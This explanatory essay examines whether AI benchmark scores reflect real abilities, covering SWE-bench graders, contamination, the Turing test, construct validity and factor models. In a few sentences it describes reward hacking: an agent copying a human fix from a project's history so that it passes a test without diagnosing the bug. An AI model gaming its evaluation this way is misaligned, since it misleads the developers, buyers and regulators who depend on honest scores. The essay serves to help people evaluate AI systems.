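# Whether AI systems that pass benchmarks have the abilities the scores suggest

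## What a benchmark score is and how it is used

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, legal assignments, software bugs to fix or physics problems. A developer runs a model on the tasks, counts the successes and publishes a percentage, which others take as evidence of a broader ability, such as writing software or reasoning. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model was tested and scored, and on how far the claimed ability extends beyond the tasks.

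Researchers had promised the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, that they would have translation and object recognition working within months or years, but they did not deliver. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA responded in the late 1980s by adopting benchmarking. It set concrete problems, provided public data for building the systems, and had the systems scored on data that the builders had not seen. The paper lists four parts of a benchmark in this tradition: a problem, a standard dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. Tests of today's language models work in much the same way, except that developers have already trained the models on much of the public internet, which may include the test data.

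### One item, from bug report to leaderboard

An item is one question or task in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces an item from a set of 500 programming tasks. It is a bug report about a function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, called `kernS`, which crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The model receives the report and the library's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to stop the crash.

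A language model on its own only produces text. To open files and run programs, it needs a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools a tester uses to run it on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the harness this research group uses. A prompt gives the model the bug report, a list of tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and an instruction not to change the existing tests. The model works in an isolated software environment with no internet access. It takes one action, such as running a command or changing a line, gets the result, and takes another. A model that uses tools over many steps like this is called an agent.

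The harness can matter about as much as the model. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, measured a score of 33% for a DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly after it overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models.

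The grader is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. In some benchmarks it is an answer key, a person or another model. For the SymPy item, it is a set of small test programs that the model never receives. One runs `kernS` on the expression that used to cause a crash and checks that it returns the right algebra. Others check that existing features still work. The model passes only if every check succeeds, so a nearly correct repair gets no credit.

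A pass on this item adds 0.2 points to the percentage that Scale AI, which made the later benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, calls the resolve rate. In a table that R&D World (2026) published in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, equivalent to 475 of 500 items, and Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. Yet the two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026); Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. One model can therefore appear twice on a leaderboard with scores nearly four points apart, presumably because of what its developer has added to it or because of chance variation between runs.

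Some leaderboards merge several benchmarks into one score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine in its Intelligence Index, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model first in November 2026, with 65 points. The combined score doesn't show which tasks the model failed.

### From score to use

Suppose a company buys a coding assistant because the model behind it scored 95%. The purchase rests on four claims:

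1. The score is correct: the model did resolve 95% of the items, and its failures were real failures.
2. The score reflects the ability it names, here the repair of software bugs.
3. The ability holds beyond the test, on code and bugs that the test did not include.
4. The ability is useful in practice, inside a product, with the company's own engineers checking the work.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, and a failure can make a model look better or worse than it is.

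The accuracy of a benchmark score depends largely on the grader. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task that called for a single space when the hidden test accepted only two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. The audit it covers, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also found tests that check too little, so incomplete repairs pass. The first kind of error lowers the score and the second raises it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

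It is harder to tell whether the score reflects the named ability. A capability is something a system can reliably do across the relevant range of tasks. Repairing ordinary bugs in Python code is a capability, and a pass on the SymPy item is one observation of it. (Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a capability.) A construct is an ability, such as reasoning, that the makers of a test want to measure but cannot observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because abstract abilities have no definite metric. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that a score of 82% therefore does not show that an agent has 82% of the capability the test was meant to measure.

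Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can make a score a poor measure of ability even when the grader works perfectly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given one item's identification number and no other information about the task, produced details of the bug report and the human repair word for word. A pass on that item is weak evidence of skill at repairing bugs. Reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring method to get a high score instead of doing the intended task, has a similar effect. An agent that found the human repair in the project's later history and copied it would pass the SymPy item without diagnosing the bug, so Epoch AI deletes that history from its test environment.

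How far the ability holds beyond the test is partly a statistical question. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify predicting performance on new items from performance on the tested ones: the model must be independent of the test data, the items must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. If a model scores 95% on 500 such items, the standard error is about one percentage point. But the prediction covers only further items from the same population. Brand and Denain found that the items in SWE-bench Verified come from twelve popular Python projects, one of which supplies nearly half, and that around 90% are repairs an experienced engineer could finish within an hour. Most engineers work on private code that no model has been trained on. Brand and Denain still thought that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models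 can fix small and medium bugs in Python projects unaided. Models have since come close to such a score, though OpenAI's finding about memorized answers weakens the inference.

A system's usefulness in practice also depends on people and software that the benchmark did not test. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines two sound findings about legal work. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both findings can be true even if the tool misses a controlling precedent in a fifth of requests. If the lawyers check the drafts without running a new search, a fifth of the finished memos will be defective because of omissions that neither study measured.

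Findings that do fit together can mislead as well. If reviewers add no errors of their own, and a draft has at most one, then

P(error in final work) = P(error in draft) × P(reviewer misses the error)

and both terms on the right have to describe the system in question. Take some invented numbers. A high-scoring system errs in 10% of its drafts, and reviewers miss 10% of errors on average over all systems, which gives 1%. Reynolds raises the possibility that high-scoring systems make more fluent errors, which reviewers are likelier to trust. If reviewers miss half of those, the real figure is 5%. Each study was right about what it measured, and the product of the two was wrong by a factor of five for the system that the benchmark ranked highest.

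### Who relies on scores

Developers lead their announcements with benchmark scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, it said the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) also reports OpenAI's qualification that Claude Fable 5.2's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Developers also use scores internally. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI says it wants valid tests because they inform deployment and safety decisions.

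Buyers compare scores with prices. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Sol level with the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A firm with a large bill for routine work might switch models based on that comparison alone. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise opens with new high scores and a 20% price cut for businesses and developers.

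Benchmark scores have influenced research funding for decades. In 1987, a DARPA speech benchmark showed that the leading AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones. That result helped dry up funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and interest stayed low until 2012, when a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Private investors can now see public leaderboards and revenue figures, and both need the same kind of scrutiny.

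Governments use test results to judge risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* for policymakers, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence on what AI can do includes gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some risk-management practices by law. A buyer loses money on a score that is too high, but a regulator has more to fear from one that is too low, because it can hide a dangerous ability.

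Such heavy reliance on a number gives people reasons to raise it, and a measure tends to become less informative once people optimize for it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, became a standard figure in model launches, but OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 because gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been exposed to in training. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, quotes a stronger claim, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is probably too strong as a general rule, since benchmarks did drive progress in machine learning under heavy competition. Hardt has called them "the mistake that made machine learning", though Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also sets out the complaints about gaming and poor transfer to the real world.

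A benchmark can also become less useful because models get better at its tasks. It is saturated when its scores can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a better model could score at most two percentage points higher.

### Which score supports which claim

Nobody seriously disputes that the models of late 2026 do difficult work. In testing before release, Anthropic's 5.2 models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its launch. Someone can accept these results and still doubt that a score of 95% on a set of old Python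 bugs predicts much about how well a model will work on a bank's private code.

Arguments about benchmarks often go wrong because the two sides have different uses in mind. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, describes a policy researcher who calls benchmarks broken and a machine-learning researcher who credits them with a decade of progress, and thinks both are right: a score can guide research without certifying that a system is ready for use. Someone might use a score to claim that one model outranks another on the benchmark's items, that a model has the ability the benchmark is named after, that it will do as well on a customer's tasks, or that the customer will benefit from using it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a score that establishes the ranking can still be too little to show whether the customer should buy the model.

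## The argument that a system can mimic intelligence well enough to pass

People who distrust benchmark scores often say that a model has only learned to look intelligent. The argument behind that remark is older than today's benchmarks, and it has four steps:

1. A metric scores a sample of a system's outputs.
2. A system without the ability can produce those outputs.
3. Developers select systems by the metric.
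4. So selection can favour systems that produce the outputs without having the ability.

By definition, a metric scores only a sample of outputs. The claim that developers select systems by their scores is empirical and well supported, although developers also care about price and speed. The claim that a system can produce the right outputs without the ability could mean only that such a system is conceivable, which a thought experiment can establish. It could also mean that a developer could realistically end up with such a system, and showing that requires evidence about the particular test.

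The argument also shows only that selection can favour mimicry. To show that it does, a critic must add the premise that mimicry is an easier way to a high score on this test than the ability itself, because a developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the best scorer will tend to get whatever was easiest to produce. The philosophical debate is mostly about what is conceivable, but it also yields some fairly precise numbers for the resources involved.

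### Turing's test and Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He considered success a sufficient sign of intelligence, but not a necessary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would fail as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

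Very simple programs can fool people for a short time. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out "father" and returned a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to it in private and asked him to leave the room. In later contests, a program called PC Therapist fooled half the judges in 1991, and one called Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, these trials were too small to support a general claim.

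Block granted Turing's defenders a much stronger test, in which the machine must be able to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, because his main concern was not that judges are gullible. He then described a machine that passes it. A huge team of programmers writes down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and the process continues until the hour is up. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows is that of the programmers.

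Block did not think the same was true of every machine merely because people made it. He thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, just as children do even if their parents did much to produce it. So the thought experiment shows that sensible answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but not that language models merely echo their training data. The lack of a guarantee is enough to make the second step of the argument true on its weaker reading.

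### The cost of storing the answers

A developer who knows a test's 40 questions in advance can store all 40 answers in a small text file. A perfect score on that test is weak evidence of ability, because a system that only looks up the answers would score as well as a competent one.

A lookup table that covered open conversation would be too large to build. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test contains 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair reply if the question is how to define intelligence, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether an actual system works by lookup.

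The computer scientist Stuart Shieber took up that practical question. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, imagines a storage device as large as the observable universe, with one bit in each of the smallest volumes that could hold one. He puts its capacity at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each further word multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 2⁵, or 32. The device is full when

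2⁵ⁿ = 10²⁰⁰

which gives n ≈ 133 words, or about 40 seconds of speech at 200 words a minute. In a later calculation, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, arrived at 37 seconds, and at 27 once he allowed for the time that signals take to cross such a device. Making the universe ten times older adds less than a second. A machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would run out of replies in under six seconds.

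Physics alone doesn't settle the matter, because a machine might happen to have stored exactly the conversations that the judges chose. Random sampling makes that unlikely. Suppose a system can handle only half of all possible conversations, and a judge tests it on *k* of them, drawn independently and at random. Shieber shows that the chance of its doing well on more than three quarters of them is below

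exp(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations. This bound is generous. By an exact calculation, a system that can answer half the questions in some large domain has only about a 1 in 900 chance of getting 30 or more right out of 40 fresh ones. Passing is therefore weak evidence on a small test whose questions the developer knows, and strong evidence on a random sample from a large domain that the system has not seen, even if both tests have 40 questions.

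All this depends on the questions being new to the system, and only the person who chose them is in a good position to know whether they are. Shieber compares a test without that safeguard to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays on topics that the programmers prepared for. An onlooker sees a fluent conversation but learns nothing about the machine's general capacity. A leaderboard reader is in the same position, and has to trust the testers that the questions were not in the model's training data.

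The calculation also rules out only pure memorization. Block foresaw a hybrid that combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. He suggested that it might do as well as most people, who misread sentences, lose interest and ramble. A language model could similarly combine some memorized answers with rules of thumb that happen to work on the test items. Experiments can test whether a given model does this, for example by altering the questions and checking whether its answers are still correct.

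### Dennett's defence of the unrestricted test

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that critics of Turing's test had failed to imagine how hard it is. In *Can Machines Think?*, Dennett (1985) argued that people misjudge its difficulty by orders of magnitude. The interrogator may ask about anything, follow up any answer and change the subject at will. In that form, he wrote, the test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He objected to the weakened versions, which he saw everywhere, according to a summary in *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986). Dennett chaired the committee of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest, for three years. His foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test*, edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2008), calls the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of the test.

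Dennett explained the logic of such tests with a test for great cities. A city counts as great if on a randomly chosen day a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A small town could pass by hiring musicians, athletes and a cook and renting a cheap Rembrandt. The test works anyway, because no town has a reason to do this.

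AI developers do have a reason, since customers and investors look at the scores. That makes the city test, a short list of requirements that someone can meet one at a time, a good model of a public benchmark. The unrestricted Turing test holds up better under the same pressure because it has no such list. Most benchmarks fall between the two. A benchmark of five hundred old software bugs has far fewer cases than there are possible conversations in English, but repairing a bug takes more than reciting a fact.

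AI systems have recently solved open mathematics problems. A lookup table is not a serious explanation of these results, because nobody had written down solutions for it to retrieve. A critic can still ask how reliably a model solves such problems and how much human help it had.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

When people ask whether a model's ability is genuine, they may be asking whether the model succeeds reliably, succeeds by the right process, or understands what it is doing.

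Reliable success means that the system keeps succeeding when the wording, details and circumstances change, so a lucky guess doesn't count. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this precise by treating a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, a model that solves a task in nine attempts out of ten is capable of it, but solving it once in twenty attempts isn't enough.

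A system succeeds by the right process when it works the answer out. Block's example of the wrong process is a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he can play chess. If one of the grandmasters left, Jones would not know what to play. Process therefore matters in practice as well as in philosophy, because it helps to predict what will happen in untested conditions. The process need not be human. Block was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours, as long as they were not lookup tables.

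In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes out excellent answers. He knows no Chinese and says he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that following formal rules for symbols (syntax) is not sufficient for grasping what the symbols mean (semantics). The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that this begs the question. As a handout from the MIT Open Learning Library explains, classical AI was a bet that manipulating symbols in the right way would produce the same mental states that people have, and Searle assumed that it would not.

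A system can succeed reliably without settling Searle's question of whether it understands. Searle stipulates that his room gives good answers however the questioner varies the questions. The Churchlands could accept all its answers and still disagree with him about understanding, so a longer or harder test would not settle the dispute. Similarly, if a model repairs 95 out of 100 unfamiliar bugs, the customer's software works whether or not the model understands it. "It doesn't really understand" is therefore no objection to a score that a vendor offers as evidence of reliable bug repair, although the vendor can't use the score to show understanding.

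Shieber compares two views of intelligence. Some people think it is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy with all the symptoms may be faking. Others think it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking that way *is* fluency. Most of the abilities that companies pay for, such as fixing bugs or translating contracts, seem to be more like fluency in Italian.

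### When a capable model fails

Mimicry makes a score too high, but a score can also be too low. Suppose a model repairs nine bugs out of ten when the prompt tells it to edit the code. If a tester writes only "Look at this bug report," the model explains each bug accurately but edits nothing, so it scores zero even though it can repair most of them.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, meaning a system's knowledge or internal capacities, from performance, meaning what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines' strange failures, asking whether they reflect a missing capacity or only something superficial. In the bug example, the model has the competence but the prompt kept the model from showing it, so the remedy is to fix the prompt and test again. A fair comparison would also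 give the same vague instruction to human engineers, some of whom would probably send back an explanation too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

A determined defender could use this distinction to blame every failure on the prompt. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer a criterion that limits such excuses: roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. They do not mean that models have wishes, and much of their paper is about what could count as "trying" in a model. On a natural reading, the model that received the vague prompt was trying to explain the bugs, so its score of zero is not evidence about whether it can repair them. It succeeded when the clear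 prompt led it to try, so on this account it has the capability. If it had also failed with a range of clear prompts, the defender could no longer have blamed the prompt.

Block similarly distinguished a disposition from a capacity. A paralysed person is not disposed to answer questions but has the capacity to, because they would answer if their body worked. Conditional accounts like these leave open how much help is allowed. A prompt that names the faulty line does part of the model's task, and one that contains the repair does all of it, which puts the model in the position of Jones at the chessboard. If only one phrasing in a thousand leads to success, it is doubtful that the model succeeds "reliably" in any useful sense.

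Testers have to look at patterns across items. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) does not diagnose a weakness from a single failed item, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer may have caused the failure. It defines capability as consistent behaviour across groups of similar tasks. But a bad prompt applied to a whole benchmark also produces consistent failure, and adding more items won't expose the mistake. Testers therefore have to vary the prompt and the harness too, as GPT-4's very uneven scores on SWE-bench showed.

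How much the failure matters depends on who is evaluating the model. A company whose engineers write hurried prompts should care how the model performs with them, so the zero may be the more informative score for it. A regulator who wants to know if a model could help someone build a weapon has to consider the best prompt anyone is likely to find.

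## Whether benchmarks measure the abilities they name

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it names. Suppose a research group writes 500 multiple-choice logic puzzles, scores models by the share they get right, and calls this a test of reasoning. That name may be wrong even if the puzzles are new to every model and the answer key is perfect, because a model might do well by knowing a lot of facts or by eliminating implausible options.

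Construct validation comes from psychology. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should check before they publish a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explained construct validation, the committee's main innovation. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks only needs the scores to predict how well they will work, which the employer can later observe. Someone who wants to measure anxiety can't check scores this way, because no single observation settles how anxious a person is. Construct validation is for traits like this, including reasoning.

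Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the method with an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relation.) X might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. A test of ambition should also correlate with students' career aims, and X doesn't. It does correlate with their friends' ratings of how tense they are. Neither result proves anything alone, but together they make anxiety the better explanation.

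### Kinds of evidence

Content evidence shows that the items are a fair sample of the tasks the construct covers. If all 500 puzzles are about seating plans, they leave out most of what people call reasoning, such as working out causes or spotting a flaw in an argument. To judge the sample, the group has to define reasoning, and the right definition depends on the purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* gives the example of mathematical ability, which a software engineer may want to measure to check accuracy in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the system with people.

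Predictive evidence shows that a score predicts results outside the test. There would be predictive evidence for the puzzle scores if the models that did best on the puzzles later found the most errors in real legal arguments.

The other two kinds of evidence come from comparing tests with one another. Convergent evidence is agreement between different tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different constructs. The puzzles should rank models more like other reasoning benchmarks do than like a history quiz does. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required both, because a test can be invalid if it agrees too closely with tests of something else. Their classic example is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its subtests correlated less with one another (0.28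 on average) than with three subtests of mental alertness (0.36), so these figures gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske also warned that every test score reflects both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave high marks for everything. Scores on two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks may likewise correlate because some models are good at multiple choice. Convergent evidence is therefore strongest when the tests have as little as possible in common except the construct.

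A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is harder to interpret than a high one. On Cronbach and Meehl's analysis, either benchmark may be a poor test of reasoning, or "reasoning" may not be a single ability.

### What benchmark makers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the makers of language-model benchmarks supply such evidence. The review covered 445 papers that introduced a benchmark, selected from 46,114 papers at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. A team of 29 experts answered the same set of questions about each benchmark. Reasoning was a common subject, covered by 18.5% of the benchmarks.

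The reviewers found a definition of the measured ability in 78.2% of the papers, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. So about 59% of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks resembled real ones. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

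Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model solves 82% of the 500 puzzles and another 80%. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the ranking could easily be luck. Because both models answered the same puzzles, comparing them puzzle by puzzle can often be more precise, but readers can't do that if a paper reports only the two percentages.

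These shares depend on the reviewers' judgment. For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement was moderate (an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The percentages could therefore shift with other reviewers, though probably not enough to make statistical testing look common. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies keep private.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which would change how the group builds its puzzle benchmark:

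- **Define the ability and its limits.** Where nobody agrees on a definition, it helps to state what does not count. Repeating a memorized answer, for instance, is not reasoning.
- **Measure only that ability.** If the puzzles require a strict answer format, test separately whether each model can produce the format, or let it retry.
- **Sample the tasks deliberately.** At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever data was handy. AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers.
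- **Be open about reused material.** Authors who adapt an older benchmark should report its weaknesses and compare scores on the two versions.

### Reasoning scores that track knowledge scores

Even a careful definition doesn't guarantee that the puzzles measure something distinct. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for convergent and discriminant evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure. The capability labels were reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or that ranked models unreliably because of answer formatting, which left 48.

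For every pair of benchmarks, they ranked the models on each and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 0.8. Desai and colleagues then compared the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label and between benchmarks with different labels.

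Benchmarks for the same capability agreed with each other, which was convergent evidence, but benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed just as strongly. Except for summarization, a benchmark's label, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", was of little use in predicting how it would rank the models.

They also checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate scores raised AUC by only 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from each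 other at least as much as they differed from tests of knowledge.

The method can detect differences between benchmarks, as it did for refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and scoring the two kinds of benchmark separately raised AUC by 0.062. Other safety labels had the opposite problem from the capability labels, because benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias, often ranked different models highest.

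Campbell and Fiske's worry that results partly reflect the method of testing was also justified. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model graded them, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

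BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to be mislabeled. Its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The passage doesn't contain enough information to tell, so the right answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A company that improved its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias without having done anything about bias.

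### Poor tests or one general ability

The agreement between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks has two possible explanations. One is that the tests are poor. Most items require some reading, some facts and some inference, whatever they are meant to test, and many share a format. If this explanation is right, a score on the 500 puzzles doesn't justify any claim about reasoning in particular.

Another possibility is that one general ability contributes to performance on many tests. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Models may be similar, because training a larger model on more and better data usually improves its reasoning and its knowledge together. A high score on a reasoning puzzle test would then be good evidence that a model is strong overall, including at reasoning, but not that it is better at reasoning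 than its other scores suggest.

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't separate out a dominant general ability. The open models they studied also ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). Shoe size and vocabulary are distinct, but they correlate among children aged four to fourteen because both grow with age. To find out whether reasoning and knowledge are also distinct in models, researchers need to account for whatever makes models better at everything.

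Factor models are the usual tool. They treat each benchmark score as the visible result of a hidden ability. In the simplest version,

score = loading × ability + error

The loading is how strongly the benchmark score depends on the ability, and the error covers everything peculiar to that benchmark, such as confusing instructions. Researchers usually standardize the scores so the average model scores 0 and most models fall between −2 and 2. Suppose the puzzles have a loading of 0.9 and a model has an ability of 1.5. The expected score is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. If the model scores 1.2, the error is −0.15.

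If two benchmarks measure the same general ability and their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is the product of their loadings on that ability. If the loadings are 0.9 for the puzzles, 0.7 for another reasoning benchmark and 0.8 for a history quiz, the puzzles have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 with the other reasoning benchmark and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the quiz. The quiz looks like the better match for the puzzles only because it is less noisy than the other reasoning benchmark.

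Now suppose that reasoning and knowledge are two distinct abilities that correlate at 0.95 across models. The puzzles and the quiz would then correlate at 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.68. With 53 models, the standard error of a correlation that size is about 0.07, so nobody could reliably tell 0.68 from 0.72. Failing to separate two abilities is therefore weak evidence that they are the same, especially when the models are few and varied.

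When there are several abilities, the factor model adds up their contributions to each score. Researchers write this as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of an AI system's scores, f its abilities, L the table of loadings and e the errors. Valid reasoning benchmarks should all have high loadings on one ability, and the history quiz should have a lower loading on it.

### Allowing for model size

Studies using factor models have repeatedly found one ability that dominates the rest. Ilić and Gignac, who studied 591 models, called theirs "artificial general ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that this dominant ability largely reflected model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that were difficult for earlier models. In a plain factor model, one factor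 accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Model size, on a logarithmic scale, explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = loading × ability + error

Making a model larger can improve an ability, and developers use scaling laws based on this to forecast performance, but two models of the same size can still differ. Kearns also transformed the scores to account for lucky guesses and for how scores level off near 0% and 100%.

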